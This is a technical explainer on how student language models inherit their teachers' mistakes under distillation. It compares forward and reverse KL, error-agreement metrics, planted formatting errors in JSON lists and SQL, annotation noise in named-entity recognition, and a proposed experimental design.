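An experimenter who counts only identical answers will miss mistakes that carry over in a slightly different form, but counting any mistake in the same place will include coincidences, since a confusing name can mislead both models. The experimenter can report counts under several definitions, but each count needs a matching one from the control student, because a looser definition raises the control's count too.

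### From one answer to a rate

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, none of which supervised another, on ten benchmarks with short answers. Each model answered every question five times. They put letters and numbers into a standard form, tracked unreadable answers separately, and paired every answer from one model with every answer from the other. Their score is

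pairs with the same wrong answer ÷ pairs in which at least one model is wrong

Suppose the right answer is 15. The supervisor answers 12 three times and 15 twice, while the student answers 12 twice, 14 once and 15 twice. Pairing each supervisor answer with each student answer gives 25 pairs. Both models answer 12 in 6 pairs, and both are right in 4. The score leaves out those 4 pairs, so it is 6 ÷ 21, or 29%. Error agreement counts only the 15 pairs in which the supervisor is wrong, so it is 6 ÷ 15, or 40%.

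A student that copies its supervisor perfectly may still match the supervisor's wrong answers less than 100% of the time, because both sample their answers. If both give the wrong answer 12 with probability 0.6, the student matches the supervisor's 12 only 60% of the time. The experimenter can estimate this ceiling by comparing two separate sets of the supervisor's own samples.

Tieman and Markou also correct for chance, using the two models' error rates and how often the other 36 models' wrong answers match on the same question. This accounts for wrong answers that most models tend to give and requires no extra training, but it doesn't replace a control student.

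If a supervisor makes a mistake at random, regardless of the prompt, a student that has picked up the mistake will make it equally often on every prompt. The experimenter can then compare the student's error rate before and after training, without pairing answers.

### A planted mistake in a list

*ErrOPD* measures this change in the error rate. All its teachers are larger than their students, so its experiments are ordinary distillation, not weak-to-strong training. The researchers planted mistakes in the teachers' writing, similar to the wrong labels planted in the experiments on yes/no tasks.

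The main task was to score eight products or product reviews and return the scores as a JSON list. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on example lists, and cut each example off after the seventh item with probability 0.2. The teachers then closed the list one item early in 19% to 22% of their outputs on new prompts. The students, which the researchers had fine-tuned on complete lists, did so in at most one of 808 outputs.

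The students then trained for 42 steps of 128 prompts each, at a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step) of 10⁻⁶. The researchers drew four outputs for each of about 200 held-out prompts, sampling each token from the model's probabilities. They measured the percentage-point change in the share of outputs that close early, from before to after training.

The students learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the outputs and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The experiments compare two ways of penalising the student for differing from those probabilities.

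### Forward and reverse KL

Both penalties are versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. At a given point in the text, let q(v) be the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) the student's. Then

forward KL = Σ q(v)·log(q(v) ÷ p(v))

reverse KL = Σ p(v)·log(p(v) ÷ q(v))

where the sums run over all tokens. Forward KL weights each token by how likely the teacher is to write it, so it heavily penalises a student that neglects one of the teacher's common choices. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight, so it mainly penalises a student for writing tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

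Both penalties reach zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A student that fully minimised either one would make the planted mistake as often as its teacher, but it would get there at different speeds. A training step changes the student's score for token v in proportion to

forward KL: q(v) − p(v)

reverse KL: p(v)·[log(q(v) ÷ p(v)) + R]

where R is the total reverse KL at that point. The extra factor p(v) makes reverse KL slow to teach a token that the student almost never writes. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same formula and stresses that the limit is on the speed of learning and does not change the best solution.

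The effect is easiest to see with only two choices, such as closing the list or continuing it. In the table, the teacher closes the list early with probability 0.2, and the last two columns show the initial push towards closing early, on the same scale.

| Student's probability of closing early | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 0.399 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.380 | 0.064 |
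| 0.03 | 0.340 | 0.122 |
| 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.146 |

At the lowest probability, forward KL pushes about fifty times as hard. At 0.10 the two are fairly close.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a supervisor's labels minimises cross-entropy, which equals forward KL plus a term that does not depend on the student. The usual weak-to-strong training therefore trains the student the same way as forward KL, without the factor that slows the learning of rare mistakes.

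### What the students picked up in 42 steps

Students trained with forward KL picked up the early close in all four model families, and those trained with reverse KL did not. The table gives the rise in percentage points.

| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, taught by 4B | 19.4% | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, taught by Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 |
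| Qwen3.5 0.8B, taught by 9B | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, taught by 9B | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, taught by 9B | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, taught by Olmo 3.1 32B | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 |

Two more teachers repeated the fourth item's ID at the fifth position in about 20% of their lists. Forward KL raised the rate of this mistake by 19.9 points in the Qwen3 student and 14.3 in the Llama student. Reverse KL did not raise it in either student.

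Reverse KL did train the students, moving them closer to their teachers on the scores in the list. The size of the training steps doesn't explain the difference either. At ten times the learning rate, reverse KL changed the Qwen3 student's weights slightly more than forward KL did, but it added less than 1 point of the error, while forward KL added about 23.

To test the explanation, the researchers increased reverse KL's push to the size that forward KL would have used, but only at the point where the student decides whether to close the list. The Qwen3 students then closed early in about 20% of outputs and the Llama students in about 24%. Tripling reverse KL's own push at that point raised the early-closing rate on Qwen3 by about 7 points. This is better evidence than comparing the two penalties alone, because the rest of the training stayed the same.

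### Mistakes that change form

The definition of a match mattered in two of the other tests. One teacher replaced the seventh item's ID with an invented string of ten tokens in 18.5% of its lists. After training with forward KL, students gave the seventh item an ID that was not in the input in 12.3% of outputs, but they never wrote the teacher's string in 2,400 outputs. Counting only identical answers would therefore have shown no copying, while counting mistakes in the same place would have shown it at about two-thirds of the teacher's rate.

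The other test used SQL, the language of database queries. The teacher was supposed to write only a query, but after 14.4% of eligible queries it added a line saying that the query returned the requested information. Students trained with forward KL learned to keep writing after the query, and did so more often than the teacher, in 25.2% of cases. They mostly added a second query and never wrote the teacher's sentence.

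In both cases the students learned the first token of the mistake but not the rest. In on-policy distillation, the student trains on outputs it writes itself, so it can practise the later tokens only after making the first wrong choice. A student fine-tuned on the teacher's finished text would see the whole mistake from the start, so it may copy the wording more closely.

Students trained with forward KL copied a one-token mistake at about the teacher's rate. A second SQL teacher changed a query's limit from one row to two in 12.9% of the queries where the choice arose. When every training prompt involved that choice, the students reached 13.5% within 42 steps. With the standard mixture, where one in eight prompts involved it, they needed 84 steps to reach 12.8%. Reverse KL produced neither kind of SQL mistake in these students.

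### When reverse KL passes on mistakes

Reverse KL usually delays a rare mistake but does not reliably prevent it. The researchers trained eight Qwen3 students for 210 steps, five times as long as before. Three of them closed the list early in 17% to 20% of outputs, and the other five did so in at most one output in 800. When the researchers repeated this test with the same task and training recipe, two of eight Olmo 3 students and one of 24 Llama students rose to about their teachers' rates. An average over runs would be misleading because no Qwen3 student settled at an intermediate rate.

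The formula also doesn't predict these speeds well. It implies that no student would pick up the mistake in 210 steps. One likely reason for the mismatch is that tokens share the model's weights, so training on other parts of the text also changes the decision to close the list.

The student's error rate before training strongly affected how much that rate rose. Among Qwen3 students trained for 42 steps with reverse KL, the rate of closing early rose by only 1 percentage point when it started at 0.05% of outputs, but by 11.7 points when it started at 0.11%. On Qwen3.5 4B, the change from a small rise to a large one came at a starting rate somewhere between 0.09% and 0.33%.

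A student can also learn a teacher's rare mistake while learning to correct a common one of its own. In one experiment, a Qwen3 student often ran past the end of the list and never closed it early. Training it with reverse KL on a teacher with a planted early-closing mistake corrected the overrun but raised early closing by 9 points. A clean teacher, trained on complete lists, corrected the overrun just as well and raised early closing by less than 0.1 points. Without the clean teacher, one could not tell whether the early closes came from the planted mistake or from learning to stop sooner.

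The delay also did not extend to natural habits in a longer run. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times the training budget, students adopted many of their teacher's characteristic phrases. Some of these phrases had not appeared in 1,024 samples from the starting student. For the median phrase in that group, training closed 97% of the gap with the teacher's usage. The phrases were mostly harmless and made of familiar words, but their adoption shows that reverse KL will not necessarily keep out a phrase that is absent at the start.

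### The same effect on style and knowledge

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found a similar difference in natural language, again with a teacher larger than its student. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often the student then answered in Spanish. Students trained on their own outputs with reverse KL mostly answered in English. Students trained with forward KL, or on the teacher's outputs with either form of KL, switched almost entirely to Spanish.

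The factor p(v) may not fully explain that result. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that when the student had already begun in English, the teacher also assigned high probability to an English continuation, despite its instruction. The student could then keep reverse KL low without writing any Spanish. Their experiment doesn't separate this effect from the slow learning of rare tokens. The intervention on the JSON lists isolates that slow learning better.

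Reverse KL would slow a strong student's learning of answers it rarely gives. These presumably include most of its weak supervisor's mistakes, but they can also include correct answers. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports that reverse KL improved students' mathematical reasoning by 6.47 percentage points but did not improve their recall of facts. Switching to forward KL restored much of the transfer of facts. Reverse KL would thus suit a student that already has the knowledge it needs, which is the favourable case in weak-to-strong training, much better than one that has to learn facts from its supervisor.

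### Greedy outputs can hide the mistake

Comparing each model's most likely answer makes sense for multiple-choice labels, but with text it can miss a mistake that the student makes in a fifth of its sampled outputs. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so a student that closes a list early with probability 0.2 and continues it with probability 0.8 will never show the mistake.

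After training with forward KL, the Qwen3 student closed early in about 13% of sampled outputs, but 99.7% of its greedy outputs were valid. Greedy outputs did reveal some damage in Llama and Olmo 3. On the dataset used for these two families, at most 95.3% of outputs could be valid because some input lists repeated an ID. Forward KL reduced the share of valid greedy outputs to 91.5–94.3% for Llama and 89.2–91.0% for Olmo 3. Greedy tests are therefore an unreliable way to detect damage, even in families where they catch some of it.

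Leaving out unreadable outputs hides mistakes too. In 13 groups that each contained both healthy and failing checkpoints, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best ranking quality, measured only on readable outputs. They picked a failing checkpoint 62% of the time, compared with 30% for a random choice. When they scored unreadable outputs as zero, they never picked a failing checkpoint. Thirteen groups is a small sample, but the reason is clear. Dropping unreadable outputs raises a model's score when it fails on hard cases.

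### Mistakes in annotated names

The planted mistakes are artificial. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) studies the natural mistakes that large language models make when they annotate training data. The task is named-entity recognition, which means finding names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, place or organisation. The annotators were gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The models fine-tuned on their annotations were much smaller, so this is also a case of strong supervisors and weak students.

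On four datasets, the fine-tuned model's F1 score was within about three points of that of the annotator that labelled its data. F1 combines the share of true names a model finds with the share of the names it marks that are correct.

| Dataset | Model trained on clean labels | Model trained on the annotator's labels | Annotator itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
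| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

The gap between the first two columns of scores shows that the labels did harm, but equal F1 scores don't show that the annotator and the model made the same mistakes. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore also had the annotator label the test set, and compared its mistakes with the fine-tuned model's.

| Fine-tuned model's mistake | Share that fell where the annotator had erred |
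|---|---|
| Missed a name | 78.9% |
| Marked part of a name, or too much text | 81.1% |
| Marked something that is not a name | 63.4% |
| Gave a name the wrong type | 55.1% |

Merdjanovska and colleagues conclude that the model largely inherits missed names and wrong boundaries, and more often makes other mistakes independently. The table is consistent with this, but some of the overlap would occur without copying. Both models can easily miss an unusual name, and because most words are not names, an unsure model naturally defaults to marking nothing. The count is also based on where mistakes occur, so it shows less about whether the two models gave the same wrong answer.

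Calling this copying requires the same count for a model trained on clean labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues trained such models and reported their F1 scores, but not how many of the models' mistakes fell where the annotator had erred. In principle, that count could be made without training new models.

The number of copied mistakes has to be divided by the right total. Published shares divide it by all of the fine-tuned model's mistakes, and a better model makes fewer. Suppose an annotator misses 200 names. A model trained on the annotator's labels misses 190 names, including 150 of those 200, and a model trained on clean labels misses 80, including 60 of the 200. The published method gives the two models similar shares, 79% and 75%, although the first repeats far more of the annotator's mistakes.

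| | Trained on the annotator's labels | Trained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Names missed | 190 | 80 |
| Also missed by the annotator | 150 | 60 |
| Share of the model's misses | 79% | 75% |
| Error agreement (share of the annotator's 200 misses) | 75% | 30% |

The model trained on the annotator's labels repeated 45 percentage points more of the annotator's misses, as measured by error agreement. The models' own miss rates are almost the same, so comparing only those rates would suggest that the labels made little difference.

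### A translation study with the control

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, studied five language pairs. They trained students on translations written by a larger teacher and controls of the same size on the original human translations, a comparison that the named-entity study lacks.

The translation study used fixed rules to count failures. For example, it counted an output as a natural hallucination if the model gave the same translation for at least five different source sentences. Students did this less often than their teachers but about 14% more often than the controls, so a comparison with the teachers alone would have suggested an improvement.

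They also counted outputs that repeated a pair of words at least ten times when the source did not. Students produced about 31% more of these than the controls, although the increase varied widely between language pairs and was absent in one. The teachers produced fewer than either group, so learning from a teacher's text can make a type of mistake more common than it was in the teacher. An experimenter who only compared the students' error rates with a control would count this as copying, so they should also check whether the teacher makes the mistake, and on which inputs.

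### Running the test on a strong student

The list experiments could be repeated with a small supervisor and a large student, a pairing that *ErrOPD* does not include. The results above suggest the following design.

1. Fine-tune two copies of the supervisor, one on clean examples and one on examples with the planted mistake. Train separate students on text from each, so that the clean supervisor shows which changes would have happened anyway.
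2. Sample the student's outputs before training and record how often it already makes the mistake. If a student makes no such mistake in n outputs, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. With 800 outputs that bound is about 0.4%, which is too high to rule out the starting rates that made a difference on Qwen3. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs.
3. Include a training method that is known to pass on the mistake. In a test on extracting names, even forward KL raised the planted mistake to only 0.6%, compared with the teacher's 14.5%, because the students rarely met the relevant choice. The absence of the mistake under reverse KL therefore meant little.
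4. Train for several times longer than the task itself requires, and use many random seeds. If each run has a 3 in 8 chance of picking up the mistake, three runs will all miss it about 24% of the time, and eight runs about 2% of the time.
5. At each checkpoint, sample several outputs per prompt with the same settings the model will have in use. Count the mistake under each definition, and score unreadable outputs as failures. Resample whole prompts, not single outputs, when calculating confidence intervals.

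The experimenter should also compare students at equal task quality, since a student that has barely trained will have copied little. For every forward-KL checkpoint that carried the mistake, *ErrOPD* found a reverse-KL checkpoint of similar or better quality with far less of it. This was also true when both students started from a weaker checkpoint and improved substantially at the task.
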